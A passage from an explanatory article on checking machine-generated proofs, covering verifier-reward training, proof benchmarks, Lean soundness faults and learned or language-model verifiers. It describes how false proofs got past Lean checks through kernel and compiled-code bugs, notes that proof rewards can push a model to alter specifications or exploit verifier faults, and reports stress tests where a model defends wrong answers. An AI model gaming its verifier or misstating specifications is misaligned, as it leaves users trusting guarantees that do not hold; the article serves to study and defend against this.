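The second method resembles Transcript Learning and the third resembles reinforcement from verifier feedback. Imitation worked best in the greatest-common-divisor experiment, but here it made the model worse. Ma and colleagues explain that a finished proof doesn't show a model what to try when its current proof fails. The amount of data may also have mattered, since an algorithm can produce millions of Bézout proofs, while DafnyBench has only about 780 programs and the researchers had to keep some for testing.

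The last reward deals with the problem that the model learns nothing when all its attempts fail. The training algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time. With a pass-or-fail reward, they then all score zero, so the algorithm reinforces none of them.

Ma and colleagues use the verifier's error messages instead. Before an attempt, they count the facts the verifier has to prove, such as that the result meets the specification or that the program never reads beyond the end of a list. An attempt scores between 0 and 1 depending on how many of these facts the verifier proves, with more weight on the most important ones. A complete proof earns 2 extra points. Partial credit affects only training, because a program still passes only if the verifier proves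 everything. An audit also rejects any program that alters the specification or assumes what it was supposed to prove.

Part of the gain came from a second model, trained only to write annotations, which could help when the first model had written correct code but couldn't finish the proof. Without it, the first model reached 88.7%. The figures for trained models may be slightly too high, because Ma and colleagues saved several versions during training and reported the one that scored best on the test programs.

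Large general models were already good at proving their answers, even without special training. Claude Opus 4.7, no longer Anthropic's latest model, passed 97.6% of the tasks that required both code and annotations and 95.4% of those that required only annotations.

Success rates depend heavily on the kind of task. On SWE-Proof, whose programs model real changes to Python projects, training raised the Qwen model's success rate for code and annotations from 56.3% to 100%. The model trained on DafnyBench succeeded on only 36.6% of simple Rust functions, up from 17.2% before training. Its training had not included Rust or the verifier used in this test.

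### Merlin-Bench

Merlin-Bench, the benchmark by Shu and colleagues, tests whether models can follow many different proof protocols without training for each one. Its 100 cases fall into three groups:

- 36 cases require a single certificate, such as a network flow together with evidence that no larger flow is possible.
- 40 cases require several rounds of questions and answers, including the sum-check protocol with up to 400 rounds.
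- 24 cases use existing tools: Lean, Dafny, and DRAT, a format for proving that a list of logical conditions has no solution.

The soundness error is at most 2^−23 in all the cases with several rounds. For the sum-check protocol, it is below 2^−50 because the verifier picks its challenges from about 2^61 numbers.

Each model works as an agent that can write and run programs, with ten minutes and one attempt per case. The table shows the average number of cases that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the less capable GPT-5.6 Terra, passed over three runs.

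| Cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Single certificate (36) | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Several rounds (40) | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Lean, Dafny and DRAT (24) | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| Total (100) | 62.0 | 41.3 |

The other models had one run each. Of these, Claude 5 Opus came closest to Sol, passing 59 cases, and Kimi K3 was last with 22. Kimi K3 passed only 3 of the 40 cases that had several rounds.

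Shu and colleagues kept a case only if Sol could complete it in time when given the solution and at least one weaker model failed without the solution, so these scores don't estimate verifiability on any natural mix of questions. Every claim in the benchmark is true, so the models never have to decide what the right answer is, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a false claim could pass the verifier.

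### Why the models failed

Shu and colleagues examined one run of each GPT model on the 40 cases with several rounds. Terra passed 9. In 7 others it had a suitable method but didn't complete the proof, and in the remaining 24 it never found an adequate method. Sol passed 24, had a suitable method but didn't complete the proof in 8, and never found an adequate method in the other 8.

Practical errors, counted separately, occurred in 18 of Terra's 40 attempts and 7 of Sol's. These included sending a message in the wrong format and losing track of the exchange. The verifier rejects badly formatted messages that a human reader might overlook, so a model can fail even when its method of proof is correct.

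How much advice helped Terra depended on the kind of advice. Practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving enough time to submit, raised the number of cases passed from 9 to 14. A general hint about the mathematical approach left it at 9. With the hint, the number of cases in which Terra lacked an adequate method fell from 24 to 18, but the number in which it failed to carry out the method rose from 7 to 13. When the prompt included an explanation of how the particular case was built and a strategy for solving it, Terra passed 22.

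The ability to run programs mattered even more. On 18 cases with a single certificate, Sol's score fell from 12 to 2 without tools, and Terra's fell from 10 to 2. The two cases that each model still passed were small. With tools, both models solved nearly all of another 18 cases based on problems with well-known fast algorithms. So programs that the model writes often produce the proofs in this benchmark, whereas the small model in the greatest-common-divisor experiment composed its proofs token by token.

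Models can also pass on what they learn from their attempts. Shu and colleagues asked Sol to write a study guide based on its attempts at the first two groups of cases. On an enlarged set of 48 Lean, Dafny and DRAT cases, Terra's pass rate was 51% with Sol's guide, 43% with a guide Terra wrote from its own attempts, and 36% with a guide written without any such attempts.

Newer models would probably do better, judging by how quickly results in Lean have improved. Nobody appears to have published Merlin-Bench scores for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude 5.5 models.

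### Proof rates in Lean

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) consists of 100 theorems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Experts have translated each statement into Lean, so the model only has to supply the proof. It can search Lean's mathematical library and test its work, but it gets only 40 turns and one submission.

By October 29, 2026, four systems had proved all 100 theorems: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialised system from Logical Intelligence. GPT-6 Astra had proved 99, GPT-5.6 Sol 83 and Terra 74. A system with a perfect score could still fail on other theorems. If the 100 theorems were a random sample, a model that failed on 3% of such theorems would have about a 5% chance of proving them all.

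Claude Sonnet 5.5 took less than six minutes and cost $0.56 per theorem on average. For the hardest theorems, success can depend on the budget. AlephProver failed four times on one algebraic geometry problem with a limit of $75 per attempt, but succeeded with a limit of $500, at a cost of $113.

Some low scores are poor measures of mathematical ability. DeepSeek V4 proved only 16 theorems, although nearly every proof it submitted was valid. It usually kept working until it ran out of turns and never submitted anything, which leaves a user without a proof just as a rejected submission would. Vals AI found the same problem in many of the weaker models, despite repeated warnings and a last turn in which submitting was the only option.

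### Proofs of new mathematics

In these benchmarks, people already know that the theorems are true. Models now also prove results that nobody had proved before, but it is harder to say how often. By August 1, 2026, OpenAI had published solutions to ten open problems by an internal version of Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's statement that the model also formalized each argument in Lean, which means a computer can check all ten proofs. But Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success, so the ten results don't give a success rate.

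## What can still be wrong when a proof is accepted?

A proof that a computer has checked can still mislead its reader. The soundness bound depends on three assumptions: that the specification matches what the user meant, that someone has proved the verifier sound, and that the verifier's code behaves as that proof assumes.

### Proving the wrong statement

Suppose Bob asks for a positive solution of x² − 40x − 84 = 0, and the model incorrectly answers 5 and sends a Lean proof that 5 is a solution. Lean might accept the proof. Every number in Lean has a type, and if the model declares x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean returns 0 whenever a subtraction would give a negative result. With x = 5, 25 − 200 = 0 and then 0 − 84 = 0, so 5 counts as a solution, as does every other natural number from 0 to 42. If the model declares x to be an integer, the left side is −259, and no proof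 that 5 is a solution exists.

The accepted proof is logically correct, but it proves a statement about a kind of subtraction that Bob didn't have in mind.

Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. "If a whole number is above 10 and below 5, it equals 42" is a true theorem, because no number meets the condition. The contradiction is easy to spot in such a short statement, but a research theorem may have a dozen conditions. If the translation gets one of them wrong, they may contradict each other, and any conclusion then has a valid proof.

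The Adam Mickiewicz University lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguish translating a statement into Lean from translating its proof. Lean can check the proof but not whether the translated statement matches the original, because the original exists only in ordinary language. The risk of a mismatch is greater if the same model writes both the statement and the proof, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards choosing a statement that is easier to prove. This is one reason the audit by Ma and colleagues rejects programs that alter the specification.

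You can test a statement much as you would a program, by trying it on cases you already understand. Putting 5 into the Lean version of Bob's equation would expose the mistake. To check that the assumptions don't contradict each other, you can look for one example that meets all of them.

Even experts may disagree about which formal statement answers a question. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports a debate among mathematicians over whether the proof answers the original question, although its logic passed checks by Lean and by checkers that community members built. The theorem shows that speeds in the fluid can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent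 Alpöge released a proof for a fluid with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported. These are different theorems, and a proof checker can't determine which one answers the original question.

### What a true theorem leaves out

A theorem can also match its specification but cover less than a user assumes. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, describes in the slides *Lean* how an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in that language and proved it correct. The theorem is that compressing data at any compression level and then decompressing it returns the original, but it covers only data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about 1.07 billion).

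Some programs fail only on very large inputs. A common method for searching a sorted list finds the middle by adding the first and last positions and halving the sum. If the program stores positions as ordinary 32-bit integers, the sum can become too large to store when the list has more than about a billion entries. A proof that covers only lists of up to a billion entries would be correct but would not reveal this problem.

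The zlib theorem also doesn't require compressed data to take up less space, as most users would expect. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The Lean version passed zlib's test suite, which is evidence, though not proof, that it does more than that.

The same caution applies to a much larger project that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips. The proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

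Each part of that sentence limits the guarantee. It covers the test programs, not every program that uses the library. It excludes inputs above the size limit and programs with several threads, which can fail when one thread changes data while another is reading it. A program that never crashes can still return wrong results. The guarantee is still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors, and in some libraries Claude had to patch bugs before the proofs would succeed.

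### What Lean's users have to trust

In Lean, a large program called the elaborator translates what a person or a model writes into a very simple formal language. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks the translated proof step by step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who doesn't need to know how a company prepared its accounts, only whether they add up. The elaborator can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through, as long as the kernel checks everything it produces.

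The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking:

| Check | What it catches | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | An unfinished proof, or honest bugs in the tools that wrote it | The imported libraries and any axioms they add |
| A list of the axioms used | Gaps hidden in the libraries, and extra axioms | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
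| lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through the kernel | Programs that add theorems without the kernel's approval | That nobody has tampered cleverly with the stored files |
| comparator, with external checkers | Deliberately malicious proofs, and bugs that some of the checkers don't share | The theorem statement, the comparator program, its isolated environment and Lean's logic |

The first level is enough for a mathematician checking their own work. The manual's higher levels are for proofs that may have been written to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and in the manual this category includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

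With comparator, the user writes the theorem statement in a separate file that the prover can't change. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, exports it as data, and checks that data outside the environment. It also confirms that the proof establishes the user's statement. If the user's file contains a mistake, comparator will check the proof against the mistaken version.

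### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The second level of checking would have caught a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepted in 2026. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the "proof", which fits in a screenshot, while Anthropic's genuine Lean proof has 13 million lines.

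The security company's researchers found the trick while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of reviewing code. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. If you asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, because nothing is there. The compiled version, which runs faster, returned the whole original string.

Lean normally works out such results from the logical definition, but a proof can also make it run the compiled code and accept the outcome without checking it. The false proof used both methods on the same expression and got an empty result from one and a non-empty result from the other.

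Any statement follows from a contradiction. If A is true, then "A or Fermat's theorem" is true. If A is also false, then Fermat's theorem must be the part that is true. The same two steps would prove that Fermat's theorem is false.

The kernel had worked correctly. Trusting compiled code adds an axiom to the proof, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms included it with the three standard ones. Those three let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as the same. A reader who sees a fourth axiom should find out what it assumes. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch between the two versions within five days.

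### Faults in the kernel

The kernel can also be wrong. Lean's developers released fixes for two serious faults within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), it let a malicious program get any theorem accepted if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already bypass the check in simpler ways, and the fault did not affect comparator.

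The second fault also got past comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). The kernel didn't fully check certain definitions that refer to themselves inside other definitions, so it could accept a proof that introduced a contradiction. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, on July 25. It had no visible gaps. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which every statement follows, and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later.

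Other faults have had similar causes. The kernel records expressions it has already found to be equal and looks them up by their hashes. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents a case in which two hashes coincided, so a comparison succeeded when it should have failed.

Independent checkers reduce this risk. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The July fault partly supports this, because nanoda, a checker written separately in Rust, didn't have it. But nanoda had a different fault at the time, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Nanoda's developers have since fixed that fault and an older one. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* records the older fault, which also let through a proof of "False".

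A second checker helps most against accidental errors. Running an interactive verifier twice with new random choices squares its soundness error, whatever the prover does. We cannot calculate a similar reduction for two programs with unknown bugs, because a prover searching for faults can look for one in each. Some checkers are also less independent than they appear. Lean's developers note that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

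AI helped to find three of the faults described here, and a model that earns rewards for accepted proofs might find such faults during training. But after a fault is repaired, anyone can check old proofs again, and any proof that depended on the fault will fail.

### How mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows what careful checking involves. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof found with Claude. It had 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, so nobody could read it all. One day later, the communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct, according to a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

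The mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean. Xataka summarises them as whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

The statement was in Mathlib before any proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it. The one-line statement is that if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, where ζ is Riemann's zeta function, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are excluded because they are already known to be zeros. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but every function in Lean has to return something for every input, so the definition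 excludes that point too.

A reader still has to check that line and the definitions behind it, above all the definition of ζ. Loeffler and Stoll's project provides indirect evidence that the definitions are right. It also used this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, ... contains infinitely many primes. A seriously wrong definition would probably have interfered with that proof.

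Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the other checks and published the results. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that all the files compiled without errors and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A comparison tool confirmed that the proof establishes the five statements Sutherland had specified, including Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is another way to catch a faulty definition.

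Alpöge's files could in theory have contained code that interfered with the checking. The checkers therefore worked on an export of the proof that contained only data. A separate rebuild on a computer with no network connection produced the same file of more than 61.5 billion bytes, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports. Five checkers accepted the proof:

| Checker | Background | Result |
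|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Written by Lean's developers | Accepted every file |
| nanoda | Written independently in Rust | Accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Has a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted the exported proof in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Has a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted the proof |
| lean4lean | Derived from the official kernel | Accepted every file, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

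The formal proofs for con-leche and con-ron matter because they address bugs that nobody has found yet. ENTER.CO credits nanoda with such a proof too, but Mint, which follows the communities' statement more closely, names only con-leche and con-ron. Gödel proved that a consistent system as powerful as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so even these proofs have to rely on assumptions that go beyond Lean's logic. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of something being wrong at about zero.

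Passing the checks doesn't show why the theorem is true. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written a draft explanation. A version with only 76,000 lines, posted on November 25, also passed Rubinstein's computer checks.

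According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ, but not the conjectures about wider families. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22 because its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

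### The papers that OpenAI withdrew

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. That left the 719 that Mehta mentions in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Buzzard's Xena Project, but it is unclear whether the three withdrawn papers did.

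If the withdrawn papers had no Lean code, their withdrawal is not evidence about computer checking. A human reader can easily overlook a sign error, such as replacing a − b with b − a halfway through an argument, but Lean would reject the step unless the two were equal.

If they did have Lean code, the error was probably somewhere that Lean doesn't check. It could have been in the formal statement or a definition, like the missing sign test that lets −53 pass as a greatest common divisor. Or the Lean proof could have been right and the written paper wrong, since Lean doesn't check that the two match. Mehta writes that the computer checks meant to confirm such results "can slip", but gives no example. Readers would need to compare the claim in the paper with the statement in the Lean file.

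### Verifiers that learn from examples

Many tasks have no specification that a formal tool could use. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of a powerful AI that writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. A weaker but trusted model has to decide whether each program matches its description. They train the weaker model to query the stronger one, using examples with known correct verdicts.

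This setup builds on prover–verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. The verifier's score depends on how often its verdict is right. The prover has a different aim, such as getting its claims accepted. In the original game, the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides. Training is meant to lead to an equilibrium with a sound verifier, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

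Anil and colleagues showed that equilibria correspond to valid proof systems if the possible strategies are restricted in certain ways. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that this need not hold without the restrictions. They constructed a task that has a valid proof system, but for which being at an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a verifier to be valid. In the equilibrium they consider, the verifier commits to a strategy first, knowing that the prover will respond to it.

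A verifier with a lower average error can have a higher soundness error. Suppose there are 100 equally common false claims. Verifier A accepts each of them 10% of the time, so its average error is 10%. Verifier B always rejects 99 of them and always accepts the last one, so its average error is 1%. Training to minimize average error would favor B. But A has a soundness error of 0.1, which repetition can reduce, while B has a soundness error of 1 because it always accepts one false claim.

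Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also consider training the verifier to do as well as possible on its worst example instead of on average, which would favour A. But the verifier can only learn from its training data, which may not include a false claim that fools it.

With ideal players, games with more rounds of questions can settle every question in PSPACE, whereas the one-message game can settle only questions in NP. These results assume the best possible strategies, which training may not find.

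Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained language models over several rounds of a game based on the original one. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate and that the verifier became harder to fool. These improvements are useful, but greater resistance to the attacks used in training doesn't give a bound for untried attacks.

Hammond and Adam-Day know that Amit and colleagues can offer a guarantee for each input. They argue that hand-written verifiers are hard to extend to real tasks, and expect the approach to scale better if the verifier learns the protocol. Their method can be applied to more tasks, but the user loses that guarantee.

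### Can learning theory supply a bound?

PAC learning theory gives a partial guarantee. *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum, Li and Sharma, 2025) applies the theory to verifiers of step-by-step arguments.

Suppose there are N candidate verifiers, at least one of which never makes a mistake. The learner tries them on m random arguments that experts have marked as right or wrong, and keeps one that agrees with the experts every time. A candidate with an error rate above ε passes all m tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate passes is therefore at most N × e^(−εm). To keep it below δ, the learner needs

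m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a billion candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2,400 arguments.

The 1% error rate is an average over arguments like those in the sample. A model trained against the verifier will produce different arguments, including more of the wrong ones that the verifier accepts, so the rate may no longer hold.

A stronger goal is a verifier that, on 99% of problems, accepts no wrong argument, however cleverly written. The same calculation works if each example pairs a random problem with a complete list of its correct arguments. The learner discards any candidate that rejects an argument on the list or would accept one that isn't. About 2,400 problems are again enough.

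Complete lists of correct arguments are rarely available, though. Even 212 and 159 have infinitely many valid pairs of Bézout coefficients, and a learner that has seen only some of the correct arguments can't assume the others are wrong. The guarantee also still holds only on average over problems.

### People as verifiers

A person can follow a sound procedure and still make mistakes, which Zhang and colleagues allow for in their theory. For each check, the task must supply a limit on how often a false claim passes when the person does everything correctly and a limit on how often the person gets the check wrong. They prove that, with these limits, the verifier can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level, whatever the model answers.

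One example is the product of two matrices. To check that A × B = C, the person picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C passes five checks with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%.

If the person gets 5% of checks wrong, a wrong C passes each check with probability at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and all five with probability at most 4%. These errors barely weaken soundness, but they affect correct claims more, because a single error leads to a rejection. If the errors are independent, the person accepts a correct C only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. With an error rate of 1%, this rises to 95%.

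Dividing a review into small checks can help if each check becomes easy enough to do reliably. In one calculation by Zhang and colleagues, five random checks meet both error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. But the calculation relies on assumptions about how tiring each task is, and the study had no human participants. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

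For most questions people ask language models, nobody knows the two numbers. For example, no random test exposes a bad legal argument at least half the time. Without such a test, the theorem doesn't apply, though a person who questions the model may well reach a better decision.

### Language models as verifiers

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses a second language model as the verifier. The first model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim it finds most doubtful. The first model may then defend the claim or change its answer. In most of the tests, the exchange lasts at most 12 turns. The system reports an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the first model has never changed it.

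On science questions from GPQA Diamond, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 verified. The system reported 77% of its answers as reliable, and 84.2% of these were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. In another test, GPT-5.4 answered and GPT-5.4-mini verified. The system reported only 43% of the answers as reliable, but 97.6% of these were right, compared with about 63% of the rest.

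These figures imply that, out of 1,000 questions, the Claude pair would report 770 answers, about 122 of them wrong. About 105 of the 230 it held back would also be wrong, so its verifier accepted more than half of all the wrong answers. The GPT pair would report about 10 wrong answers and hold back about 212 wrong ones, so its verifier accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers. However, it also held back nearly half of the right answers.

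Even the 5% is an average, measured with a model that was trying to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues later ran two stress tests in which they told the first model to defend a wrong answer. The verifier rejected most of these defences, but a model trained against this verifier might be more persuasive.

The method can also stop working on harder questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields, accepted answers were right about as often as rejected ones for some of the weaker pairs of models, and less often for others. Sedoc and colleagues think this happens because the verifier lacks the subject knowledge to detect a bad argument. Zhang and colleagues looked at both sets of questions and also found that the results depended on the task and the pair of models.

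Sedoc and colleagues state that formal soundness and completeness do not carry over to their system. They suggest checking whether the answers the verifier accepts are correct more often than those it rejects. If they aren't, the verifier can't be trusted on that kind of question. This comparison requires a set of similar questions with known answers.
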